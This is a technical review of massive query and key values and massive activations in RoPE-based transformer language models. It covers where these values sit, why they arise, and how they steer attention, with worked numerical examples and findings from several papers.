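# Massive activations in transformer attention and the capabilities that depend on them

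## Attention, rotary positions and two kinds of large activation

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Attention is the operation that brings information from earlier parts of the text to the position the model is processing. The model computes a query vector and a key vector for each piece of text, and the match between queries and keys determines how much information comes from each position. In most current open models, a few entries of these vectors are many times larger than the others, and they occupy the same few places in the vectors for most of the text. Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) called these entries massive values in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*. When they overwrote the massive values in three models of seven to nine billion parameters,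 the models could no longer find a number hidden in filler text and failed most arithmetic word problems, but they still correctly answered most questions about which country a city is in.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers, called its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In the Llama family, each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes Llama's design as a strong influence on later open models such as Qwen and Mistral.

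Each block adds its output to the vector it receives. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks, so whatever one block adds stays there unless a later block adds its negative. The entries of the stream are its channels, and an activation here means the number in one channel for one token at one depth.

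Before a block reads the stream, the model rescales the token's vector. Most Llama-style models do this with RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper substitute for an older normalisation method. RMSNorm divides every entry by the root mean square of all n entries,

RMS(a) = √((a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²) / n),

and multiplies the result by a learned gain. Leaving the gain aside, the vector (3, 4, 0, 0) has a root mean square of 2.5 and becomes (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). The vector (30, 40, 0, 0) becomes exactly the same thing. Only the proportions between entries reach the block.

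When one entry is enormous, this normalization shrinks all the others to nearly zero. Suppose a stream has 4,096 channels, with 2,000 in one of them and 0.2 in all the others. The root mean square is about 31, so the large entry shrinks to 64 and the others to 0.0064. The block receives a vector that consists almost entirely of one channel and has lost nearly everything particular to the token. No entry can exceed the square root of the number of channels after this step, so 64 is also the maximum.

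### Queries, keys and value vectors

An attention block contains many heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the design. Each head multiplies the token's normalised vector by three matrices and obtains a query vector, a key vector and a value vector, commonly with 64 or 128 entries each. The score between the query of token m and the key of token n is

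s(m, n) = (qₘ · kₙ) / √d,

where d is the number of entries and the dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. Vaswani and colleagues divided by √d because the dot product of two vectors with d independent entries of variance 1 has variance d. They suspected that, without the division, large scores would push the next step into a region where training signals almost vanish.

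That next step is the softmax, which turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

w(m, n) = exp(s(m, n)) / Σⱼ exp(s(m, j)).

The sum runs over token m and the tokens before it, because a mask blocks later tokens. The head then adds up the value vectors of those tokens, each multiplied by its weight. Another matrix maps the total to the width of the residual stream, and the block adds the result to the stream. Queries and keys therefore determine which tokens a head copies from, and value vectors determine what it copies. Despite their name, massive values occur in queries and keys, not in value vectors. Overwriting them at one layer can make a head copy from the wrong tokens, but it doesn't change the value vectors at that layer.

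Adding the same constant to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so a large entry affects the weights only if it changes some scores more than others. For example, three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding 5 to each score raises the exponentials to 1,096.6, 403.4 and 148.4 but gives the same weights, because adding a constant c multiplies every exponential by exp(c), which cancels between the numerator and denominator. If only the third score rises by 5, the factor does not cancel, and the third token's weight rises from 0.090 to 0.936.

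So a large entry affects the attention weights only to the extent that its contribution to the scores varies from key to key. If a head with d = 128 has 15 in one dimension of the query and of every key, that dimension adds 225 to each dot product, or about 20 to each score. This is far more than the differences in the example above, but the weights don't change, because every score rises by the same amount. If a single key held 0 in that dimension instead, its score would be about 20 lower and its weight would be practically zero.

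### Rotary position embedding

Apart from the mask, nothing in the formula so far depends on token order. Vaswani and colleagues encoded this order by adding waves of different lengths to the embeddings. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed rotary position embedding (RoPE) in *RoFormer*, which rotates the queries and keys instead. RoPE is now the most common choice for standard attention, according to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026).

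RoPE splits the d entries of a query or key into d/2 pairs and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. Each pair has its own frequency,

θᵢ = 10000^(−2i/d), with i = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1,

and for a token at position m, RoPE turns pair i by an angle of m·θᵢ radians. A pair (x, y) becomes

(x cos mθᵢ − y sin mθᵢ, x sin mθᵢ + y cos mθᵢ).

RoPE's rotation changes the arrow's direction but not its length. In many implementations, dimension i is paired with dimension i + d/2 rather than with its neighbour, so a single pair with large entries appears in plots as two bands half a vector apart.

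The dot product of two arrows depends on their lengths and on the angle between them. When RoPE turns the query by mθᵢ and the key by nθᵢ, the angle between them changes by (m − n)θᵢ. Move both tokens 100 positions further along and both arrows turn by an extra 100θᵢ, which leaves the angle as it was. EleutherAI's *rotary embeddings*, an early explainer from 2021, gives this as the intuition behind the method. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, write the whole dot product as a sum over pairs. Each pair contributes

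|q⁽ⁱ⁾| · |k⁽ⁱ⁾| · cos(φᵢ + (m − n)θᵢ),

where the bars denote the lengths of the two arrows and φᵢ is the angle between them before any rotation. Absolute positions have dropped out, and only the distance m − n remains.

The frequencies vary widely across pairs. In Llama-2-7B, where d = 128, pair 0 turns by 1 radian (57 degrees) per token and completes a circle every 6.3 tokens. Pair 63 turns by 10000^(−126/128), or about 0.000115, radians per token, so a full circle takes about 54,000 tokens. Over the model's context of 4,096 tokens, this pair turns by only 27 degrees. The table gives each pair's contribution when both arrows have length 1 and point the same way before rotation.

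| Distance in tokens | Fast pair (i = 0) | Slow pair (i = 63) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 1,001 | −0.39 | 0.99 |
| 4,000 | −0.73 | 0.90 |

A fast pair can distinguish the previous token from the one three places back. Barbero and colleagues point out that it carries meaning poorly, because inserting a single word disrupts its contribution. A slow pair gives nearly the same result wherever the matching token is. The slow pairs make up the low-frequency dimensions, and in Llama-2-7B the slowest 18 of the 64 never complete a circle within the context. Some later models slow them further by raising the base of the formula. Llama 3 uses 500,000 instead of 10,000, so the slowest pair takes about 2.6 million tokens to complete a circle when d is 128.

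RoPE rotates the queries and keys but not the value vectors, so in standard models it makes the attention weights depend on position, but not the values. *RoVE* (2026) rotates the values as well, to remove this asymmetry.

### Massive activations and massive values

Two kinds of unusually large number turn up in these models, and their names are easy to confuse.

Massive activations are extreme entries in the residual stream. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) loosely defines them as entries with a magnitude above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median of the stream at that depth. For a short sentence, Llama-2-7B has about 40,000 activations at a given depth, and at most four of them are massive. The largest reaches about 2,600 where the median is 0.2. They occur only in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full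 stop or line break. They appear suddenly in the output of layer 2, keep almost the same size until layer 30, and then fade. Llama-2-13B has only two, both at the first token. The content of the text hardly affects massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B the whole vector of such a token keeps nearly the same direction across tasks and inputs.

Massive values are large entries in the queries and keys. Jin and colleagues found them in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and other models with RoPE, at similar dimension numbers in different heads. An entry counts as massive when its size over the whole prompt is more than five times the average for its head. Massive values are present from the first layer onward and recur in the same dimension across most tokens, whereas a massive activation occurs at a particular token. *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features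 in Large Language Models* (Jonasson, 2025) independently described much the same pattern and located most of it in dimension pairs that never complete a rotation.

The literature does not consistently distinguish massive activations from massive values. Jin and colleagues themselves write of massive values in the residual stream when they summarise earlier research. In Llama-2-7B, massive activations do not exist until layer 2 has finished, so they cannot be the source of the massive values in the first layer's queries and keys. In later layers, however, massive activations do affect the keys. A token with massive activations gets a nearly constant vector out of RMSNorm, as in the worked example with the 2,000, and therefore a nearly constant key. Many heads give such tokens a large share of their attention regardless of what the tokens mean, and these tokens are usually called attention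 sinks.

### Ablation, prefilling and decoding

Researchers can find out what an internal quantity does by ablating it, which means overwriting it and seeing which behaviour changes. The result depends on the replacement value. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations of Llama-2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they replaced each activation with its average value instead, accuracy was 68.94%. Together, these results show that the model depends on the massive activations as constants, and that their small variations from text to text have no effect the benchmarks can detect. Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero did no harm, so the drop in accuracy was not a general effect of zeroing activations.

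For massive values, the timing of the overwriting also matters, because a model answers a prompt in two phases. During prefilling, it processes all the prompt's tokens together, stores their keys and value vectors in a cache, and produces the first token of the answer from its output at the last prompt token. During decoding, it writes the rest of the answer one token at a time. For each new token, every head computes a query, a key and a value vector, adds the key and the value vector to the cache, and compares the query with all the stored keys.

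Jin and colleagues overwrote massive values during prefilling only. They argue that interfering in both phases would damage the model's basic command of language, so a failure could no longer be attributed to processing the prompt. Damage from prefilling still affects decoding, because a wrong attention output in one layer alters the residual stream, from which every higher layer computes the keys and value vectors it stores. A one-word verdict on a film review is therefore produced directly by the disturbed phase, while a worked solution to an arithmetic problem comes mostly from undisturbed decoding steps that use a damaged cache.

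Jin and colleagues conclude that massive values matter far more for contextual tasks, where the model must find the answer in the prompt or work it out from the prompt, than for factual recall, where the answer comes from the model's weights. Raw scores alone are not enough to establish this, because guessing gets about half of true-or-false questions right but almost never retrieves a hidden number. What do massive values do to the attention scores, and which capabilities fail without them?

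## Where the large query and key values sit, and what produces them

Jin and colleagues identify massive values over a whole prompt, not token by token. For dimension d of head h, they square the query entries of all tokens s, add them up and take the root:

M[h, d] = √(Σₛ Q[s, h, d]²).

They do the same for the keys. A dimension counts as massive if its M is more than five times the average M of its head. They chose the factor of five empirically.

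For example, suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and a head has 128 dimensions. In 126 of the dimensions every entry has size 1, so M, the norm of a dimension's entries across all tokens, is 10. In the other two every entry has size 15, so M is 150. The average M for the head is then 12.2 and the threshold, five times the average, is 61, so both large dimensions count. If their entries had size 5 instead, M would be 50 and the threshold 53, and neither would count, because large dimensions also raise the average and therefore the threshold. At most 25 of the 128 dimensions can exceed the threshold.

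Because M adds up the whole prompt, a dimension with one entry of 150 and 99 entries of size 1 scores about the same as a dimension with 15 at each of 100 tokens. The rule therefore can't show that massive values recur from token to token, but two papers provide evidence that they do. *Accurate KV Cache Quantization with Outlier Tokens Tracing* (2025) found that entries within the large key dimensions are fairly uniform, apart from a few tokens whose entries are unusually small. *TriAttention* (2026) divided the length of the average vector by the average length of the vectors, a ratio that reaches 1 when all tokens' vectors point the same way. In Qwen3-8B, before rotation, the ratio is close to 1 in the vast majority of heads. A few large entries of constant sign are enough to make the ratio high. For example, if two dimensions hold 15 at every token and the other 126 hold entries of size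 1 with random signs, the ratio is about 0.88.

### The same dimensions in every head

Jin and colleagues plotted M as a map, with heads on one axis and dimensions on the other. In Llama-2-7B, the dimensions that the heads share appear as bright stripes, in pairs half the vector's length apart. *Not All Dimensions Are Equal* (2026) shows the same spacing in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where a head with 64 dimensions peaks at dimensions 26 and 58, which are 32 apart.

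*Hurwitz Quaternion Multiplicative Quantization for KV Cache Compression* (2026) reports that in some layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the largest key dimension is more than 250 times the median. Much of the evidence on massive values comes from work like this on storing cached key and value vectors in fewer bits. A 4-bit number has only 16 levels, so if those levels must cover an entry of 250, entries near 1 all round to zero. Plain 4-bit storage raised Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, to 18,079, while a method that handled the outliers separately kept it at 9.69.

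*Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), a survey, describes persistent large dimensions in keys but none in value vectors. *VAR-Q* (2026) measured this difference in transformers that generate images and video. Of the largest 1% of dimensions for one prompt, 53–62% stayed in the top 1% under all ten prompts tested for keys, compared with 7–14% for value vectors. So value vectors in these models have some large entries, but their location depends mostly on the input.

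### Why one band can look both fast and slow

Jin and colleagues say in their main text that the massive values in Llama and Qwen lie in low-frequency dimensions. In their appendix, they describe the same kind of stripes in the same model families as lying in "high-frequency regions", and they don't explain the discrepancy.

This mistake is easy to make because there are two ways of pairing dimensions. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) notes that the widely used Hugging Face library pairs dimensions half a vector apart. Jin and colleagues write their formulas for pairs of neighbouring dimensions, but their mirrored stripes fit the Hugging Face layout. The table shows how much the pairing matters in a head with 128 dimensions and RoPE's original base of 10,000.

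| Dimension | Tokens per full circle, halves paired | Tokens per full circle, neighbours paired |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8,400 | 230 |
| 63 | 54,000 | 540 |
| 64 | 6.3 | 630 |
| 114 | 8,400 | 23,000 |

If a model pairs neighbouring dimensions, the rotation frequency falls steadily from the first dimension to the last. If it pairs dimensions across the two halves, the frequency falls until dimension 63, returns to its maximum at 64, and falls again. A stripe at dimension 50 then has a low frequency, but the neighbour formula would wrongly give it a fairly high one. Jonasson had to reorder the dimensions of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which pairs neighbours, before comparing it with other models.

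Measuring each pair separately avoids the problem, and the results support the main text. In *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026) found the pair of key dimensions with the greatest length at each token, took the most frequent such pair in each head, and averaged its position over all heads and layers. The last column below is calculated from these average positions and each model's base and training length.

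| Model | Average position of the band | Circles completed over the training length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 117 of 128 | 0.29 |
| Llama-2 | 54 of 64 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3 | 43 of 64 | 0.18 |
| Phi-3 | 37 of 64 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 | 51 of 64 | 0.11 |

The bands are low-frequency in all five models, though not at the very slowest pairs. In Phi-3 the band is only slightly past the middle of the range, but its pair still turns through less than half a circle. Oka and colleagues' band is the longest pair, which need not pass the five-times rule, but in Llama-2-7B it lies in the region where other work finds the large entries. *RoSA* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest query activations towards the high-numbered end of each half.

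### The case that RoPE is the cause

Jin and colleagues attribute the bands to RoPE. Their broadest evidence is a table of thirteen models and model families. The bands appear in all nine that use RoPE, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Phi-3, and in none of the four that don't, which are GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Jamba.

The split has no exceptions, but the two groups differ in much more than RoPE. GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT are older designs with a different normalisation and learned position vectors. Jamba uses attention in only one of every eight layers and a recurrent design called Mamba in the rest. Its maps contained just two heads, too few to show whether heads agree. Jin and colleagues also made the maps for these models from a single prompt, a word problem, and judged them by eye.

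The paper's comparison of GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX is suggestive, but it cannot isolate the effect of RoPE. The paper treats the models as a controlled pair that differs only in RoPE, but GPT-NeoX-20B is also about seven times as large as the largest GPT-Neo model. It runs its attention and feed-forward blocks in parallel instead of one after the other, and it lacks the 256-token window that restricts half of GPT-Neo's attention layers.

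The bands also appear in the vision-language models LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL. LLaVA-1.5's language model derives from Llama and probably inherited them. Qwen2-VL is more informative because its image encoder, a separate transformer that uses RoPE to encode height and width, also has the bands, in a slightly different form.

They also argue that RoPE causes the massive values because these occur only in queries and keys, the vectors it rotates. But value vectors, which RoPE does not rotate, also play no part in the query-key dot product. Anything that acted through the attention scores would produce the same contrast, with or without a rotation.

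The position of the stripes is better evidence. In a model without RoPE, shuffling the 128 dimensions of a head in the same way for queries and keys would not change any score, so dimension 50 of one head has no special connection with dimension 50 of another head, or with dimension 114 of its own. RoPE creates both connections because it gives each pair of dimensions, such as 50 and 114, a fixed frequency that is the same in every head. If the size of an entry depends on its frequency, one would expect stripes at matching positions across heads and half a vector apart within each head.

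RoPE explains why heads agree on the dimensions better than it explains why a head has a few dominant dimensions at all. *Not All Dimensions Are Equal* found that a few dimensions also dominate the attention scores in GPT-2 Medium, which has no RoPE. This is compatible with Jin and colleagues' negative result for GPT-2, because each head could have its own dominant dimensions, and the map would then show no stripes.

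### Large entries come from learned weights

RoPE cannot create massive values by rotating small ones. A rotation preserves the length of a pair, so the larger of its two entries can grow by a factor of at most √2, as when (10, 10) becomes (14.1, 0). A factor of 250 must therefore be present before the rotation. Consistent with this, Jin and colleagues found no significant difference between maps made before and after the rotation. Since RoPE has no trainable parameters, they conclude that the massive values form gradually during training.

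*Tailoring the Quantization Space for 1-Bit KV Cache Compression* (2026) reports that the distribution of entries in key dimensions changes substantially after RoPE. This is compatible with the previous finding, because a sum of squares over the prompt mostly hides the change. For example, if a fast pair holds (10, 0) at every token before RoPE, both dimensions swing between −10 and 10 across the prompt after RoPE, while a slow pair barely changes.

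*VAR-Q* traced large key entries to particular weights. Each dimension of a key comes from one row of the key matrix, so a row with large weights tends to produce large entries. Ranking dimensions by the norm of their rows alone identified 35–42% of those in the top 1% by entry size, compared with 1% by chance. Including the later steps of the computation raised this to 55–63%. The same ranking identified only 5–6% for value vectors. *VAR-Q* studied image and video generators, so these percentages may not carry over to language models.

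In language models, the unevenness likewise appears only with training. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, measured how strongly each pair contributes to the attention scores of Qwen2.5-1.5B. With random initial weights, the contributions were nearly equal. After training, a limited range of low frequencies supplied most of the total, and this pattern hardly changed between general instructions and arithmetic problems. Oka and colleagues followed a small model as it trained on Wikipedia text. No band was present after the first pass through the data, but a clear one had formed by the sixth and stayed in the same place afterwards.

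### Why training favours certain frequencies

Oka and colleagues explain the band's position by how much each pair can vary. Suppose a pair's contribution follows cos(mω), where m is a position in the training text and ω the pair's frequency. If the pair turns very slowly, the cosine is almost constant. If it turns many times, its variance settles at 0.5. The maximum lies between these cases, at 0.54, for a pair that turns through 3.66 radians (0.58 of a circle) over the training length L. This gives the position

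j = (d/2) · log(L / 3.66) / log(base).

For Llama-2, with d = 128, L = 4,096 and a base of 10,000, the formula gives 49, while the measured average is 53.5. The measured position is higher than the formula's value in all five models, by 2% to 19%.

The formula also predicts that the band should move when the base or the training length changes, and it does. In 16-layer models with a base of 10,000, raising the training length from 512 to 2,048 moved the band from position 30 to position 52 of 64. This is stronger evidence for RoPE's role than the table of models, because Oka and colleagues changed one setting at a time. But the calculation does little to explain the size of the massive values. A variance of 0.54 is only 8% above 0.5, which hardly seems enough to produce entries many times larger than the rest.

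Wu and colleagues derive the ideal frequency from the training data instead. If a prediction depends on information up to W tokens back, a useful pair should not turn more than half a circle over that range, because beyond that point different distances give the same cosine. Among pairs within this limit, the fastest separates distances best, so the ideal frequency is π/W. For W = 1,000, this is 0.0031 radians per token.

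They tested the prediction on artificial sequences of 4,096 numbers, divided into blocks that shared a hidden value, and trained a two-layer network on each block length from 32 to 2,048. The average frequency the network used was inversely proportional to the block length, with a constant of 3.02, compared with the theoretical value of π. In 12-layer language models trained on synthetic arithmetic problems, longer problems also led to lower frequencies. Longer training texts contain longer dependencies, so this account could also explain Oka and colleagues' result.

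Both explanations fit poorly with that of Jin and colleagues, who argue that massive values sit in slow pairs because these carry little positional information, which leaves room for meaning. Wu and colleagues object that a slow pair still varies with distance, only more gradually. The location of the bands can't settle this disagreement, and Jin and colleagues rely on their ablations to support the claim about meaning.

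### Models that normalise queries and keys

Many recent models, including the Qwen3 family of 2025, normalise queries and keys before comparing them, which is called QK-norm. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) describes the usual form, which applies RMSNorm to each head's query and key separately, with a learned gain for each dimension. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) points out that, with this normalisation, a token can no longer sharpen its attention with a longer query, or attract more attention from every query with a longer key.

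Normalisation preserves the proportions within the vector, and the five-times rule depends only on those proportions. For example, if 126 dimensions have entries of 0.3 after normalisation, the remaining two can have entries of 7.6, which is 18 times the head's average. The gain can also strengthen the stripes, because heads usually share one set of gains, so a single large gain enlarges the same dimension in every head. *VAR-Q* found that the gain on the keys amplifies outliers in the models that have one.

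Evidence from trained models is consistent with this. Oka and colleagues measured a band in Qwen3 despite its QK-norm. In *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, Shi, Yin and Li (2026) trained models of 380 million parameters with and without QK-norm. They removed one pair's contribution at a time and recorded how much the attention weights changed, which measures a pair's influence rather than the size of its entries. A band of influential pairs appeared in both versions, at positions 21–22 of 32 with QK-norm and near 23 without it. Qwen3-4B had several such bands, at positions that varied with depth, so one pair of stripes running through the whole model is too simple a description of it.

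*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that QK-norm suppresses fixed-channel outliers in the residual stream of small models. Those outliers are massive activations, so their decline is not direct evidence about the massive values in queries and keys.

### Models that rotate only some dimensions

Some models apply RoPE to only part of each query and key, so rotated and unrotated dimensions can be compared within the same head, with the same training data and optimiser. Phi-1, a small code model, rotates 32 of the 64 dimensions in each head. Jonasson plotted all 64 before rotation and found the two bands of large values in the rotated half, around pair 12 of 16. DeepSeek-V2-Lite rotates 64 of 192 dimensions and also has large entries in its slowly rotating pairs, but Jonasson's statistics leave out the unrotated dimensions.

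Liang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *Block-GTQ*, provide indirect evidence from a wider range of models that some pairs have more energy, meaning larger squared entries, than others. They stored keys at an average of 3 bits per entry and gave more bits to the pairs with more energy, which would gain nothing if all pairs had equal energy. Compared with equal allocation, this reduced the average error in the attention scores in all 367 layers of ten model configurations. The reduction was 33% for Llama-3.1-8B, 49% for Qwen3-8B and 38% for GLM-4-9B. The pairs are therefore still unequal in Qwen3-8B, which has QK-norm, and in GLM-4-9B, which rotates only some dimensions.

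According to *Pipeline-Native Transformers*, Gemma 4's full-attention layers rotate only the fastest quarter of the pairs, all of which complete a circle within about 200 tokens. The slow pairs that hold the bands in Llama and Qwen don't rotate in these layers. *LeRoPE* (2026) motivates such designs by noting that even a slow pair eventually drifts over a long text, which disturbs any meaning it carries. By the shuffling argument, the unrotated dimensions are interchangeable, so large entries there should not line up across heads unless a shared gain amplifies some dimensions more than others. A map of Gemma 4's queries and keys would test this directly.

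There is less evidence on models that mix layers with and without RoPE. Shi and colleagues trained hybrids in which every fourth layer used full attention without rotation, but they compared these models on retrieval and commonsense benchmarks, so their results don't show whether the unrotated layers contain massive values.

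## How the large values steer attention

The attention score is a sum with one term for each rotary pair, so one can work out the effect of a single large pair separately from the rest. Call the term of pair i tᵢ. The score is the sum of these terms divided by √d, and the softmax takes its exponential:

exp(s) = exp(t₀/√d) × exp(t₁/√d) × exp(t₂/√d) × …

Each pair therefore multiplies a token's weight by its own factor before the weights are scaled to sum to one. In a head with 256 dimensions, √d is 16. If both arrows of a pair have length 1, the term lies between −1 and 1 and the factor between 0.94 and 1.06. If both have length 12, the term can reach 144 and the factor about 8,100. If the arrows in the other 127 pairs all have length 1, their terms add up to at most 127, even when the two arrows in every pair point the same way. With random angles, the terms mostly cancel and typically add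 up to about 8, a factor of 1.6.

The product of the query and key lengths is only an upper bound on what a pair of dimensions adds to the attention score. Barbero and colleagues found that in Gemma 7B, the slowly rotating pairs had the longest vectors on average at every layer. But a pair's contribution also depends on the cosine of the angle between its query and key vectors, and a contribution that is the same for every key cancels out in the softmax.

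In heads that attend at a fixed distance, large values can have little influence on which token gets the attention. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for heads that give at least 10% of their attention, on average, to the token a fixed number of places back, from 0 to 4. Most of these heads kept the pattern when the prompt consisted of random tokens. Before rotation, their queries or keys point in almost the same direction at every token, so the differences between scores come mainly from RoPE. Fast and medium pairs produce the peak, and slow pairs contribute little. Even with arrows of length 12, the term of a pair that turns by 0.001 radians per token changes by at most 0.14 per step, so massive values in slow pairs barely help the head tell neighbouring positions apart.

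### A Gemma 7B head that falls back on the first token

Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B in which a token directly after an apostrophe attends to the apostrophe, and every other token attends to the special marker at the start of the text. One slow pair, number 118 counting from 0, stands out in this head. It turns only about a quarter of a circle over the model's context of 8,192 tokens.

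In this pair, all tokens except the first have approximately the same query, (−4.1, 11.3), and approximately the same key, (11.2, −3.5). The first token's key is (−2.5, 1.3). Before rotation, the pair contributes

- for an ordinary key, (−4.1)(11.2) + (11.3)(−3.5) = −85.5
- for the first token's key, (−4.1)(−2.5) + (11.3)(1.3) = +24.9.

Gemma 7B's heads have 256 dimensions, so dividing by √256 = 16 gives −5.3 for an ordinary token and +1.6 for the first token. The gap is 6.9, so this one pair multiplies the ratio of the first token's weight to any ordinary token's weight by exp(6.9), or about 990.

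Most of the gap comes from the penalty on ordinary tokens rather than the bonus for the first token. If the first token's key were (0, 0) in this pair, its relative advantage would still be about 210-fold. The pair barely changes the ordinary tokens' attention weights relative to one another, because they all receive nearly the same penalty.

Barbero and colleagues also plotted the total scores in this head, apparently after the division by 16. The first token scores about 2, an apostrophe directly before the current token about 7, and all other tokens between 0 and −12. They did not remove the pair, but these scores are enough to calculate the effect of removing it. The table assumes 20 visible tokens, with a score of −4 for each ordinary one.

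| | Pair present | Pair set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the first token | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Score of an ordinary token | −4.0 | 1.3 |
| Score of an apostrophe directly before | 7.0 | 12.3 |
| First token's weight if there is no apostrophe | 95.5% | 2.1% |
| Apostrophe's weight if there is one | 99.3% | 99.97% |

If the pair were zeroed, the head would still detect apostrophes, because the apostrophe and the other ordinary tokens would lose the same penalty. Barbero and colleagues attribute this detection to the fast pairs, which are also active in the head. The damage would occur mostly at tokens that do not follow an apostrophe. At each of these, the head would lose its default behavior and spread its attention over 19 unrelated tokens, adding a mixture of their value vectors to the residual stream.

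The default holds at every distance within the context. By the cosine formula, the term for an ordinary key stays negative, falling from −85 at distance 0 to −141 at about 4,500 tokens and then rising to −102 at 8,192. The term for the first token's key stays positive, rising from 25 to 34 and then falling to 20.

### Rotary offset features

Because the ordinary keys' term dips, this pair also penalises distant tokens more than near ones. Jonasson found the same behaviour in other models and called such pairs rotary offset features. He averaged each head's queries and keys over all positions, then calculated how each pair's term changes as the distance p between query and key grows. The average represents large pairs well, because a pair's direction varies less from token to token when its average arrow is longer. It does not represent a few exceptional tokens, including attention sinks.

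A pair is a rotary offset feature if its term at every distance up to the context length, p_max, is lower than at distance 0. To see which pairs can meet this condition, let φ be the angle from the query to the key before rotation, measured counterclockwise from 0 to 2π. As the distance grows, RoPE turns the query counterclockwise relative to the key, so the angle shrinks and the term is

|q| · |k| · cos(φ − pθ).

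The general formula given earlier has a plus sign because it measures the angle in the opposite direction. Jonasson's paper also uses a plus sign, but its bounds follow only with a minus sign. His measurements in Phi-1 are consistent with the minus sign. The longest arrows in pair 0, which turns by 1 radian per token, start about 1 radian apart and line up at distance 1, as one would expect in heads that attend to the previous token.

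If φ is less than π, the query turns towards the key and the term rises at once, so the pair fails the condition. φ must therefore be greater than π. The angle then shrinks towards π, where the cosine reaches its minimum of −1, and the term rises again beyond that point. Because cos(φ) equals cos(2π − φ), the term is back at its starting value when the remaining angle is 2π − φ. By then the pair has turned through φ − (2π − φ) = 2φ − 2π. This must not happen within the context, so

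p_max · θ < 2φ − 2π, or equivalently φ > π + p_max · θ / 2.

That is the bound on the angle. Since φ cannot exceed 2π, the total rotation p_max · θ must also stay below 2π, which gives the bound on the frequency:

θ < 2π / p_max.

In other words, the pair must not complete a circle within the context.

Phi-1 has 16 rotary pairs, with θᵢ = 10^(−i/4), and a context of 2,048 tokens.

| Pair | Radians per token | Rotation over the context | φ must exceed |
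|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00316 | 6.48 | 6.38 |
| 11 | 0.00178 | 3.64 | 4.96 |
| 12 | 0.00100 | 2.05 | 4.17 |
| 15 | 0.00018 | 0.36 | 3.32 |

Pair 10 cannot be an offset feature because it turns through more than a full circle (6.28 radians). Jonasson gives its rotation as 6.38, which is actually its angle bound, but the conclusion holds because both numbers exceed 6.28. Pair 12 qualifies if its query and key start more than 4.17 radians (239 degrees) apart. The length of the longest arrows jumps between pairs 10 and 11, as the frequency bound predicts.

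In one Phi-1 head that Jonasson examined closely, the term of pair 12 is about −35 at distance 0. If φ is 4.2 radians, just above the bound, the term falls to −71 at a distance of about 1,060 tokens and returns to −39 at 2,048. Since √d is 8 in Phi-1, the drop from −35 to −71 lowers the score by about 4.5, which divides the token's weight by about 95 relative to a token at distance 0.

Pair 12's term barely changes over the first 50 tokens, so removing it would raise all nearby scores by about the same amount and leave their relative weights unchanged. The faster pairs in this head sum to a peak at distances 0 to 2, but because they are periodic, their sum nearly reaches that peak again at several long distances. Pair 12 lowers those later peaks, which would otherwise make the head also attend to some tokens hundreds of places back.

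To test the bounds, Jonasson treated every key pair whose average arrow was longer than 6 as an outlier and checked how many outliers lay within the bounds.

| Model | Outliers | Meet the frequency bound | Meet both bounds | Meet both, with 0.1 radian of slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 634 | 97% | 88% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,242 | 95% | 72% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 640 | 92% | 66% | 84% |

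These shares are far above chance. About 30% of all pairs meet the frequency bound, and the angle bound allows about 35% of the possible angles for those pairs, so random placement would put about 10% of outliers within both. For arrows longer than 12, every outlier in all three models meets the frequency bound. The evidence from DeepSeek-V2-Lite is weaker than it appears, because its 640 outliers come from only 40 distinct rotary keys, each shared by 16 query heads.

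The bounds are much better at excluding pairs than at identifying the large ones. Of the pairs that meet the frequency bound, only about 16% are outliers in Phi-1 and 6% in Llama-2-7B. A head needs few offset features, perhaps only one, and the bounds do not determine which eligible pair becomes an offset feature or how long its arrows are.

### How a short key attracts attention

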